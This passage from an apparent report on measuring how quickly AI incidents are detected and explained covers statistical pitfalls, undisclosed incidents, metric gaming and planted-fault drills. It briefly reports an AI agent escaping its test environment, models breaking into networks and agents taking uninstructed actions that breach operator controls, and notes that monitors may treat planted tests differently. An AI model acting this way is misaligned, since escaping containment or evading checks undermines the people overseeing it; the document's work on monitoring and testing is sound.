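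The data also concern outages, which customers can usually see for themselves, and the companies graded severity themselves. This makes the data weak evidence about AI failures that nobody notices for months. But the VOID does show that readers can't tell from a list of durations which failures mattered, so anyone who publishes detection times should publish severity next to them.

### The case for keeping MTTR

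Many engineers have read these criticisms and still use MTTR. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* (2026) put it in the consultancy's "Adopt" category, as one of several good leading indicators of a software team's performance. DORA, the software delivery research programme behind these measures, had already renamed and redefined MTTR in 2023 as failed deployment recovery time, which covers a much narrower set of failures. Such failures should vary less than incidents in general, so their average should be more informative.

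Fenton (2023), in *How to Measure DevOps Mean Time to Recovery (MTTR)*, calls the measure useful for industry-wide research but warns that it can mislead. That fits the formula, because a survey of thousands of teams can average out noise that would overwhelm any one team's data. A very large company may also have enough incidents to average out the noise. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud service used incident metrics to decide where to invest in reliability.

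Companies that sell incident software tend to take a middle position. Rootly's *Incident response metrics* recommends fixing one definition, reporting each severity level separately, and publishing the mean alongside the median and the 90th percentile (the duration that nine in ten incidents fall below). This is good advice for a company with hundreds of incidents, but with only ten, the 90th percentile falls somewhere between the two slowest, which in the example took 20 and 320 hours. In *Going beyond MTTx and measuring “good” incident management*, another vendor, incident.io, says it would never "cancel" MTTR but calls it a blunt instrument. It adds that the number can rise sharply when a team has done everything right.

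De Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, are harsher in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*. They think MTTR produces false insights and bad incentives when incidents are rare, but accept that engineers can't tell managers to stop measuring. Nash suggests counting how many people and teams each incident needed, how many colleagues read the write-ups, and how often somebody averted a failure. These counts are useful for learning from incidents, but an outsider couldn't use them to judge whether an AI company detects its failures in hours or months.

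Whether an average is useful for AI incidents depends largely on how many there are. A provider can reasonably track the average for thousands of similar server faults, but if it has only a few dozen incidents, ranging from a slow server to an agent entering somebody else's network, it should publish the individual times.

### Incidents missing from the average

Every figure so far describes failures that somebody found. Suppose 100 failures occur, a company detects 60, and each of the other 40 has already lasted longer than any of those took to detect. The median for the 60 is the time that half of them took. The median for all 100 lies between the 50th and 51st fastest, close to the slow end of the 60. More generally, if the company misses a share m of its failures,

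median for all failures = the time by which a share 0.5/(1 − m) of the detected failures had come to light

If m is 40%, that share is 83%. If m is above 50%, the median isn't among the detected failures. But nobody knows m for real incidents.

This bias is greatest for recent years, because their slow cases have not surfaced yet. Suppose ten failures begin each January, and five are detected after a week and five after 400 days. A report written that December includes only the five quick ones, so the average is 7 days. Two months later the other five are detected, and the average for the same January rises to about 204 days. A company that groups failures by their date of onset will therefore tend to look better in its latest year than in earlier ones, even if nothing has changed.

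Outsiders also miss the failures that companies find but don't disclose. They can look for disclosures in the reports that companies listed on US stock markets must file with the regulator, the SEC. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 entries from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies. For each entry, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident.

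| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Much of the general language was only loosely relevant, and it matched both the technology and the harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. The seven incidents in the first two rows mostly involved large losses or legal action, with reported impacts of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. Only two of the 42 incidents the study graded as severe were among the seven.

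The result looks solid for the filings it covers. To check their keyword searches, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the other 300 incidents and found no missed disclosures. That is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. A rate that high would add about 21 disclosures, and the total would still be below 10% of incidents. When the study excluded incidents whose 12-month window had not yet ended, 97.2% of the remaining incidents lacked a specific disclosure, compared with 97.7% in the full sample.

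The study doesn't suggest that the companies broke the law. Companies generally have to report what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's bad answer rarely qualifies. The incidents were also already public, because the database relies on media reports. The study shows that people who read only the filings would miss nearly all the incidents the media had covered, but it can't measure how many incidents received no coverage.

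It also leaves out 243 incidents at private companies. Anthropic, for example, filed for a stock-market listing only in October 2026, according to Hoefer's article. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, often in generic terms.

AI developers may have a very large number of unreported incidents. In September 2026, *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) summarised an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, many of them not yet public. Some came from tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave, so the total is not a count of failures.

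Any average the companies publish before they finish reviewing that backlog is provisional, because even a small share of real incidents in it could change the average substantially. Suppose a company has disclosed 100 incidents with a median time-to-detection of 3 days. It is reviewing 20,000 episodes, and one in 100 turns out to be an incident that went unnoticed for more than 60 days. Those 200 incidents bring the total to 300 and raise the median to more than 60 days.

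### Better numbers without better safety

A company can also improve its average by changing how it counts. The table shows the effect of some of these changes on the original ten failures, which had a mean of 40 hours and a median of 8.5 hours.

| Change | New mean | New median |
|---|---|---|
| Date the 320-hour failure from the first confirmed damage, 300 hours after it began | 10 hours | 8.5 hours |
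| Reclassify that failure as a near miss | 8.9 hours | 8 hours |
| Count the 2-hour failure as five, because it set off five alerts | 29 hours | 5.5 hours |

Each change could be an honest decision, unless someone chooses the rule after seeing the times. FireHydrant warns that staff may hesitate to raise problems, or may even misreport data, when their bonuses depend on a metric.

Official definitions also leave some room for this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards and security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant" actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's policies or controls. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the most capable AI. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control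 incident. Somebody has to decide which actions are significant, and classifying more cases as near misses shortens the list of incidents.

The definition also excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions. This exclusion makes sense for studying why models act on their own, but a company that adopted the definition halfway through a series of measurements would drop these incidents from its average. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near misses as part of preparation. Publishing detection times for near misses too would remove most of the benefit of moving a case between the two categories.

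The end of the interval is just as flexible. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but staff stopped the training run only two and a half hours later, according to Parekh. OpenAI could truthfully publish 15 minutes as its detection time. But if nobody read the flag for two hours, time-to-detection as defined here was two hours. *Why Your MTTR Number Is Wrong (And What It's Not Measuring)*, a post by a security vendor, describes the same problem in security teams, which often stop the clock when an analyst closes the ticket. That can be hours or days before anyone has removed the threat.

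Time-to-explanation is the easiest measure to shorten. Suppose four investigations would take 5, 10, 30 and 60 days to reach an explanation that survives testing, a mean of 26 days. If the company closes each one after 5 days as a "configuration error", the mean falls to 5. Three of the explanations may be wrong, but nobody will find out unless the failures recur and somebody compares them with the closed cases. An honest mistake also lowers the mean, as when Anthropic published an account of its models' break-ins in July 2026 and later withdrew it. When evidence overturns an explanation, the company should reopen the case and keep counting from the original detection. It should also publish how often it reopens cases for this reason.

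### Counting the misses

All these problems come from not knowing when failures began or how many there were. Planners know both for planted failures, which they introduce on purpose at recorded times, so they can also count the ones nobody found. For instance, a provider could slip transcripts containing wrong drug doses into its reviewers' queue, or release a faulty model version inside a sealed copy of its systems.

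Suppose a company plants 20 faults and waits 90 days.

| Day | Found that day | Still unfound | Share still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 7 | 4 | 12 | 60% |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 40% |
| 90 | 0 | 8 | 40% |

The company found 12 of the 20 planted faults and missed the other 40%. The median time to detection is 7 days among the 12 it found, but 30 days among all 20, because the tenth and eleventh fastest detections both took 30 days. If the failures had been real, the company would have known about only the 12 and reported a median of 7 days.

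The eight remaining faults are censored, which means that the company knows only that finding them takes more than 90 days. It therefore can't calculate the mean for all 20, but the mean must be at least about 44 days, which is what it would be if the company found all eight on day 91. Leaving censored cases out makes an organisation look faster than it is. It can also make improvement look like decline. If the company got better and found the last eight faults on day 80, the median among found faults would rise from 7 days to 30, even though the company was now finding every fault.

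Plotting the last column of the table against time gives a survival curve, which in medical statistics usually shows the share of patients still alive. The curve starts at 100% and steps down whenever somebody finds a fault. The median is the first time the curve reaches 50% or less, here day 30. If the curve levels off at 40%, waiting longer is unlikely to help, but a curve still falling on day 90 suggests that the company would find more faults with time.

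The calculation is slightly harder if some faults leave the test early. Suppose a software update on day 10 accidentally removes two of the 12 faults that nobody has found yet. Counting them as missed would be unfair, and ignoring them altogether would waste the ten days in which nobody found them. The Kaplan–Meier method, named after two American statisticians, multiplies the share that survives each step, using only the faults still in play:

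share still unfound = (1 − 4/20) × (1 − 4/16) × (1 − 4/10) = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 36%

The last step divides by 10 because an update had removed two of the 12 faults. The method assumes that those two were about as hard to find as the rest, which is false if the update removed them because an engineer had half-noticed something odd.

The same method works for real incidents still under investigation. If a company has explained six of ten incidents and the other four have been open for 50 days, it should include those four as censored when it reports time-to-explanation. Otherwise, the company could improve its median by putting off hard cases.

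Twenty faults are still a small sample. If a company misses eight of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 19% to 64%, so a fall from 40% to 30% the next year would be weak evidence of improvement. Estimating the rate to within about ten percentage points would take nearly 100 faults. A company could plant that many transcripts but could not practically stage that many elaborate incidents.

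Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain undetected. If a team finds 60% of the planted faults and 30 real ones in the same period, and the two kinds are equally hard to find, there were probably about 30/0.6 = 50 real faults, 20 of which the team missed. Equal difficulty is a strong assumption, and if real faults are harder to find, the true number is higher than 50.

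### Exercises that already work this way

Banks run the most thorough tests of this kind. Under TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018, a financial firm hires attackers who study the criminals likely to target it and then try to break into its live systems over about three months. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, and none of them are on the security team. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders compare records to establish when each step happened and when, if ever, somebody noticed it.

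This gives realistic detection times, but few of them, because a test may cover only a handful of scenarios. Such a test is therefore much better at revealing particular weaknesses than at estimating a miss rate. If the attackers get stuck, the organisers can help them past the obstacle, so the times for later steps come from a partly artificial attack.

Software companies inject faults far more often. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random to check that the service survives. *A How-To Guide for SREs*, published by Gremlin, a company that sells fault-injection tools, presents such experiments as one way to shorten detection times. Companies can run hundreds of them, which solves the problem of sample size. But Chaos Monkey worked during office hours, when engineers were there to respond, so its results are weak evidence of how a company would handle a failure on a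 Saturday night. Alarms also already catch dead servers well, so a company could score 100% on such tests while missing every failure in which a healthy server returns a harmful answer.

Exercises about AI itself have mostly been discussions. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry for its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents. SecurityWeek reports that the aims included improving how organisations share information and assessing how participants would respond. In a tabletop exercise, the organiser describes an incident and the participants talk through what they would do. This can reveal gaps, such as nobody having the authority to switch off a model at night. It can't measure time-to-detection, because the organiser begins by telling everyone that something has gone wrong.

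Even discussions are probably rare. Hengesbaugh writes in *Preparing for AI incidents* (2026) that many organisations have tested their plans for cyberattacks, but few have updated them for AI. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop that covered gaps in preparedness, among other topics. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and new resources for model developers as areas for further work. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends drills that cover detection as well as response, and tells organisations to validate their monitors.

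Some useful tests would cost almost nothing. The same guidance recommends a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, which an organisation can test by sending it a message. A few trial emails to Services Australia's security inbox, at different hours and on different days, could have revealed before September 2026 that a tip might wait a day and a half. Planting transcripts of known failures among those that reviewers read is nearly as cheap. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice. If an AI provider's reviewers recognise 40 of 50 planted failures, their recall is about 80%, with a plausible range of 66% to 90%. The provider can use that figure in the formula for sampled review.

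To test explanation as well, the planner has to know the cause of each fault, as in the auditing games that researchers play with specially trained models.

### Unrealistic faults and forewarned staff

People can plant only faults they have thought of, and their monitors are likely to check for those already. If a company's engineers write both the alarms and the test faults, the results will probably overstate its readiness. Copies of real failures are better, especially ones the monitors missed at the time, as long as nobody has tuned the monitors to them since. It would be better still to let an outside group choose the faults and keep some secret for later tests.

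Staff who expect a test also pay more attention. If a company always holds its exercise in March, its detection times may not be representative of the rest of the year. Choosing random dates and telling as few people as possible both help. The company can measure the effect of warnings by announcing some test periods and not others. If staff find faults after a median of 2 days with a warning and 9 days without one, the company should publish the 9-day figure.

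AI monitors raise the same concern, because models are getting better at recognising artificial scenarios. A monitor may examine a planted transcript more carefully than a real one, or dismiss it as a test. Building planted cases from real transcripts, with one step changed to a harmful one, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Planted failures can also do harm. Nobody should plant wrong medical advice where real patients will read it, so some failures have to be tested in an isolated copy of the system, where detection may differ from detection in normal use. Frequent drills may also lead staff to mistake a real incident for an exercise and wait for someone to call it off. One person on duty should therefore have a list of the planted faults and be able to say within minutes whether an alarm is part of a test.

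### A scorecard

A company that publishes detection and explanation times should also publish enough detail for readers to notice these problems. The example below combines the 11 failures from the start of this section with the 20 planted faults. Its other figures are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Distribution | 11 failures; median 9 hours; the two slowest took 320 and 1,440 hours |
| Share missed | 8 of 20 planted faults unfound after 90 days |
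| Who noticed | Alarms 5, staff 3, users 2, retrospective review 1 |
| False alarms | 600 in the year |
| Severity | Two serious failures, detected after 12 and 320 hours |
| Explanations | 6 tested and still standing, 1 overturned, 4 open |

The severity row most changes how the results should be read, because a serious failure took nearly two weeks even though the median was 9 hours. False alarms matter because a team could find all 20 planted faults on the first day by flagging every conversation. In the example, alarms caught five real failures but also went off falsely 600 times, or about 12 times a week, which a small team could handle.

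Combining the rows into a single score would be a mistake. Fast detection of trivial faults would then make up for missing a serious one, and companies would soon learn which row was easiest to improve. The table should come with the definitions of onset, incident and explanation, and the date the company adopted them.

A company with only three incidents in a year needs hardly any of these statistics. It can publish the dates for each incident, who noticed it and what the investigation found, and readers will learn more from that than from an average of three numbers.
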